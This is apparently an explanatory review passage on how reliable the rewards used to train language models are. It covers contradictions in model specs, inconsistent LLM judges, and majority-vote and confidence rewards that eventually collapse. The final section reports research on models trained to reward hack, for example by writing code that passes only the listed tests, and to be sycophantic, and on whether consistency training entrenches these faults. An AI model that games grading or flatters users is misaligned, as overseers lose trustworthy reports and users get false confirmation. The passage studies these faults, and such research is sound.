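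Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote user requests that force a choice between two values, using 150,000 random pairs and including versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This produced over 410,000 requests, and the researchers analysed a varied subset of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and a judge scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

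Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar. When a wide range of answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

The instruction to "assume best intentions" often conflicted with the safety rules. Suppose a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has uses in research. Helping breaks a safety rule, while refusing assumes the worst of the user. If the rules counted equally toward the reward, both answers would earn the same reward, like the short and the complete answer about the passport. If the trainer instead picked one rule at random each time the prompt came up, it would sometimes reward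 helping and sometimes reward refusing, like the answer key that alternates between 2 and 3.

The 9.7% figure does not measure how often the rules contradict each other, because the requests were designed to force hard choices, a verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure, and all five models could have made avoidable mistakes. Zhang and colleagues support their interpretation by examining individual cases. They studied finished models, so they did not measure how much a contradiction slows or distorts training.

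The judges also disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it less factual. Counting a failure whenever at least one judge objected would raise the failure rate from 9.7% to 49.4%, so whether an answer passes can depend more on the choice of judge than on the answer itself.

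### Judges that are stricter about one rule than about many

A single judge can also contradict itself. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and doesn't want to be lectured about consulting doctors. The answer calls melatonin generally safe, gives a dose and says "I'd probably try it for a few weeks". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke a rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice. The same model found no violation when it was shown the answer with 57 rules, including that one.

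Liao and colleagues at Princeton University tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using a shortened version of the Model Spec as the rules. A third of the conversations came from real users, a third from Zhang and colleagues' requests and the rest from a catalogue of strange model behaviour. Each judge said "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether an answer broke a rule, first for each rule in a separate call and then for the whole set. An answer breaks the set if it breaks any rule, so the verdict on the set should match the most severe verdict on a single rule. Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when these two verdicts differ.

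With two rules, the judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations. With all 57, the rate was 40% to 80%. Some of this increase follows from the definition of inconsistency, since each added rule gives the separate checks another chance to find a violation. A judge that wrongly found a violation in 1% of its separate checks would find at least one in 2% of conversations with two rules and in 44% with 57.

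Comparing verdicts on the same rule avoids this problem, and the judges were still more lenient when they saw the full set. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the share of answers judged to break the rule changed significantly when the judge saw the full set, and it almost always fell. When the judges had to list a verdict for every rule before judging the set, their overall verdict almost always matched the list, so they were not simply failing to add up their own verdicts.

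Leniency is sometimes reasonable. Many of the largest differences concerned style rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A plain answer to a technical question may seem to break such a rule when a judge considers only that rule, but the other rules can justify excusing the answer. However, the same leniency appeared with rules on self-harm and illegal behaviour. In one conversation, a passenger who had been drinking asked whether to take over from a more drunken driver, and the model told her to do so immediately. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged that this advice encouraged illegal behaviour when given only the rule on that subject, but described it as encouraging safe behaviour when given the full set.

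Liao and colleagues also tried stating which rules take priority, as the original Model Spec does. This made three judges more consistent and two less consistent, and did not significantly change the sixth. Even when they counted missed violations only for the highest-ranking rules, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations.

### Three attempts to make judges consistent

Requiring a judge to list a verdict on every rule did not reliably make it more consistent. Compared with simpler prompts, this requirement made three judges more consistent and two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, less consistent.

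Further training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train Google's Gemma-4-31B to give the same verdicts on the full set of rules as it had given on each rule separately. On new conversations, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on single rules. The average length of its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training judges to match the verdicts they give when they see each criterion alone.

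This training makes a judge's verdicts consistent with each other, whether or not they are correct. If Gemma's verdicts on separate rules are too strict, the trained judge learns to be too strict about the full set as well. Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction, towards the verdicts on the full set, would be equally valid. The developer has to choose between the two directions because the rules do not determine which verdict is correct.

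The third attempt, a procedure called RuleForge, changed the rules but not the judge. One copy of Gemma rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for conversations that can still be read in different ways. Liao and colleagues ran it ten times and tested the two most successful sets of rules. With these, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all test conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent on 4.0%. Both sets added explicit priorities and exceptions. They may work less well with other judges, because Gemma was also one of the three judges that became more consistent when Liao and colleagues added the Model Spec's own priorities.

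Liao and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these judges, so they did not measure how the inconsistency affects what a model learns. The effect probably depends on how the trainer uses the judge. If the judge always sees the full set, it may repeatedly reward answers like the one about melatonin. That would be a systematic error. In the arithmetic experiment, wrongly accepting answers sometimes stopped or reversed learning.

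Checking every rule separately can make rewards too rare if an answer must pass every check to earn one. An answer with a 98% chance of passing each of 57 independent checks would pass all of them only 32% of the time. With somewhat stricter checks, most groups would contain no rewarded answer, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Adding up the separate verdicts would avoid this, but then an answer could make up for breaking a safety rule by being warm and concise.

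## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Liao and colleagues trained a judge to match its own earlier verdicts, whether or not they were right. Other researchers train policies on the same principle when they have no answer key, rewarding a policy for giving its most frequent answer or for being confident. This training directly tests whether consistency can replace correctness.

### How a vote becomes an answer key

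In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their method test-time reinforcement learning because it trains a model on a test's questions without the answers. Each question goes through four steps.

1. The policy writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one, and the most common result becomes the answer key.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
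4. GRPO updates the policy. A new vote decides the key when the question comes up again.

Suppose a policy answers "1+1=" with either 2 or 3, and five answers decide the key. If each answer has a 60% chance of being 2, the chance that at least three of the five are 2 is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

A policy that is right 60% of the time therefore gets the right key 68% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time gets it 32% of the time. The last column of the table gives J when the five answers that decide the key also earn the rewards.

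| Chance of a right answer | Right key, 5 votes | Right key, 25 votes | Right key, 101 votes | J, 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | +0.79 |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% | +0.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% | −0.30 |
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | −0.79 |

When a verifier makes random errors at a fixed rate, J is the same for every policy, but with voting, J depends on the policy. If 60% of the policy's answers are 2 at the start, training makes 2 more common, which raises J and makes the next key more reliable. If only 40% are 2, training makes 3 more common instead. Errors under voting therefore affect both how fast the policy learns and which answer it ends up with, which depends on where it started.

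Taking more votes corrects only some of the errors in an answer key made by majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of error. Sometimes the sampled answers happen to favour one that isn't the model's most likely answer. The probability of this falls exponentially as the number of votes grows. In other cases the model's most likely answer is itself wrong, and more votes can't correct that. The votes generally don't reveal this error either, because a wrong answer with 60 votes out of 64 looks as reliable as a right one. The paper proposes a method that changes the model less when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but it addresses only the errors due to chance.

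When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than 50% of the votes, as long as it gets more than any other answer. It can win with 30% if the wrong answers are scattered, but it loses with 45% if a single wrong answer gets 50%. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that right answers are often in the minority on complex reasoning problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards information, since every answer that loses the vote earns 0, however good it is.

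### What voting gained

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on three maths tests and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training for four of their models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
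| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The abstract of *TTRL* highlights a relative gain of about 211% on AIME, which is 27 percentage points, or about eight more of the 30 problems. The gains on GPQA were much smaller. The two maths models started close to the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions, and a vote among answers that are nearly guesses is poor evidence of which option is right.

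The trained models also did better than the majority vote of the untrained model, even though that vote had supplied the first answer keys. Zuo and colleagues say this is possible because the keys improve along with the model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, both its single answers and its majority vote among 16 answers kept getting more accurate. This effect can't appear with the sum, which is only one problem, because the improvement depends on practice with some problems helping with others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it had not trained on, so it had learned more than its own answers to particular questions.

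Part of the gain on Qwen models probably depends little on whether the votes are right. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewarding format alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 about half as much as rewarding the majority answer did. Llama's gain of 15.1 points is better evidence for voting, because rewards unrelated to correctness seldom help Llama models on maths.

### Confidence as a reward

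A trainer can also reward the model's confidence, which doesn't require comparing answers. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called self-certainty. The reward is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, averaged over all the tokens in the answer.

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the distance would be

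−½ log(4p(1 − p))

This reward is 0 when p is 50%, 0.51 when it is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%. The formula doesn't depend on which token is right, so a policy that gives 3 a probability of 99% gets the same reward as one that gives 2 a probability of 99%.

### Gains that later disappear

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that voting and confidence rewards have the same basic effect of making the policy's likely outputs even likelier. For voting, they show that with a KL penalty of weight β for leaving the current policy, one round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by at most e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the most common answer starts at 60%, its share can rise to at most 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. Real updates produce only part of this increase.

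They prove that repeated rounds lead the policy to give only the answer that was most common at the start, assuming that this answer stays the most common throughout. In *TTRL*, the majority vote became more accurate during training, so the assumption doesn't hold for every problem, and the result describes a strong tendency rather than a strict limit.

To test this tendency, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

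They then trained the same model on about 17,000 maths problems with majority voting. At first, it did at least as well as a model trained on correct answer keys. Later, its answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. In tests of five such rewards with many training settings, He and colleagues found that nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000 steps. Rahman and colleagues also found that such rewards fail in long training.

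Accuracy remained stable for all 600 steps when the model trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when it trained on 512 or more. Repetition can't explain the collapse, because the model saw each problem about 600 times in the set of 32 and only about 38 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues suggest that a small set lets the model learn each answer separately without changing its general behaviour much. By their measure, the policy trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

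This helps explain the success of TTRL, whose tests contain 30 to 500 questions. But stable votes aren't necessarily right. In another run, the initial votes were wrong on nearly all of the 32 problems, and the model still improved on AIME. As with Shao and colleagues' wrong answer keys, the improvement must have come from something other than information about the right answers.

He and colleagues also use the collapse to test how well a model suits reinforcement learning. They count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards from voting match those from a correct key. The count ranged from 34 to 383 across seven models. The model that collapsed first gained 0.4 points on AIME from ordinary training with correct keys, and the one that lasted longest gained 17.1. The test requires correct answers, because they define it by comparison with rewards from a correct key, although they present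 the method as needing none.

### Two internal rewards instead of one

A policy can satisfy an agreement reward without solving anything, for example by answering every problem with 1. Joarder and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind and tried to prevent it by combining agreement with self-certainty.

They used seven answers per problem and rewarded each with the share of the seven that gave the same result. If four answers agree, each earns 4/7, and an answer that stands alone earns 1/7. They used self-certainty as the reward for confidence. They normalized the two rewards separately before adding them, as in GDPO, because self-certainty would otherwise have dominated. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

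| Rewards | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 75.0% at step 60, 71.8% at step 120, 0.0% at step 140 |
| Confidence | Highest around steps 40 to 60, 22.4% at step 160, 0.0% at step 340 |
| Both | 65% to 73% until step 200, 56.6% at step 240, 1.1% at step 260 |
| Both, with an extra penalty | 68.3% at step 160, about 89% of its peak at step 340 |
| Correct answer keys | 74.9% at step 160, about 98% of its peak at step 340 |

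The two rewards failed in different ways. When rewarded only for agreement, the policy wrote longer and longer responses that ended in the same few results. When rewarded only for confidence, it cut its responses from about 990 tokens to about 100 and filled them with fixed phrases. Combining the rewards made both strategies less rewarding, but training still collapsed, about 120 steps later than with agreement alone.

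The extra penalty, called KL-Cov, kept the model stable for the rest of the run. It applies to the 2% of tokens whose probability and advantage are most strongly linked, typically tokens that are already likely and that training would make more likely. Changing their probabilities reduces the policy's reward, so its answers stay more varied. The penalty seems to work by limiting how far the policy can exploit the two rewards; it adds no information about which answers are right.

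With the penalty, the policy came close to matching one trained on correct keys. At step 160, it scored 51.6% on MATH-500, compared with 55.2% for correct keys, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4%. That model and two others kept at least 95% of their best accuracy until the end of training. However, these runs lasted only 200 to 340 steps, and Joarder and colleagues ran each setting once and claim only that the method resists collapse.

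The reported lead of 45.9 points over confidence alone on GSM8K also depends on comparing the methods at step 160, long after the confidence run had passed its peak. Agreement alone had reached 75.0% at step 60, more than the combined method achieved at step 160. But choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers, because the agreement reward can keep rising as accuracy falls.

### Checking an answer instead of repeating it

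A model may be able to check an answer more reliably than it can find one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, finding 3 × 7 + 5 takes some search, but checking it takes one short calculation. They had two small Qwen models judge their own expressions and used these judgments as rewards.

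Both models ended with higher accuracy than they did with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct expressions kept rising. The model still supplies its own reward here, so independence from the model can't explain the difference. The verdict works better because it depends on whether the expression equals 26 rather than on how often the model writes it.

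*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a check to voting. It describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains votes from round to round, and it uses a tool to verify answers so that the vote can be corrected. Both approaches stop relying on agreement alone, but they need tasks where answers are easy to check, which excludes many of the questions for which trainers lack an answer key.

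### Consistency in models trained to misbehave

The experiments described so far concern right and wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) study what happens when the behaviour a model repeats is undesirable. They used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, so their results apply only indirectly to rewards.

They first trained seven models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults:

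- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for example by writing code that works only for the listed tests.
- Emergent misalignment: after learning to give risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

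Each faulty model then produced new training examples for itself by one of five methods. It could choose the most confident of three answers, let a separate ranking model choose among answers sampled in different ways, or keep only answers that stayed the same in another format. It could also revise its first draft, or score its own answer and put the score before it. Africa and Mani trained the model on these examples and measured the fault again.

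Two further methods train for consistency directly, using pairs of prompts in which one is plain and the other adds a cue that invites the fault, such as a user's wrong answer. One trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and the other to have the same internal activations. The table gives average changes in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The control is a model trained on its own most likely answers, without selection or revision.

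| Fault | Rate before | Five methods, average | Same output | Same activations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly became rarer, while sycophancy became more common. Results varied widely between runs, often by more than the average change. The large reductions in the two middle columns also need caution, as some of those models may have stopped hacking because they could no longer do most tasks. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, models trained by these two methods scored only 26% and 28%, close to guessing, compared with about 52% for the other five methods.

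Africa and Mani attribute the pattern to how stable each fault is. The sycophantic models gave nearly the same reply every time, a confirmation followed by praise, while the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. Training for consistency would then strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking. The control supports only part of this account. It reduced reward hacking by almost as much as the average of the five methods, so most of that effect may come from further training on the model's own answers, whether or not they are selected for consistency. But it left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that the selection or revision step contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

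The results here also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. In the two models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suspect that larger models hack more uniformly, but they used only one random seed per setting and did not test this directly.

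Another experiment replaced some of the labels for reward hacking with answers from two other models. One had 8 billion parameters, the same size as the model in training, and the other was stronger, with 70 billion.

| Share of labels replaced | Change in hacking, labels from the 8B model | Change in hacking, labels from the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
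| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Labels from the weaker model made the training more effective, while labels from the stronger one nearly cancelled its benefit. Africa and Mani suggest this is because the weaker model's answers were more varied, or closer to what the trained model would write itself. The size of the effect is unclear. They give a starting rate of 22.8%, so hacking can't have fallen by 39 percentage points, and the figures may be relative changes. The two results without any replacement should also be the same but differ by 5.4 points, which gives an idea of how much runs vary.

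The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 8-billion-parameter source was the base model or the version trained to follow instructions. In either case, better labels did not improve the model's behaviour, so a trainer can't assume that replacing a model's own answers with a stronger model's will fix a fault.
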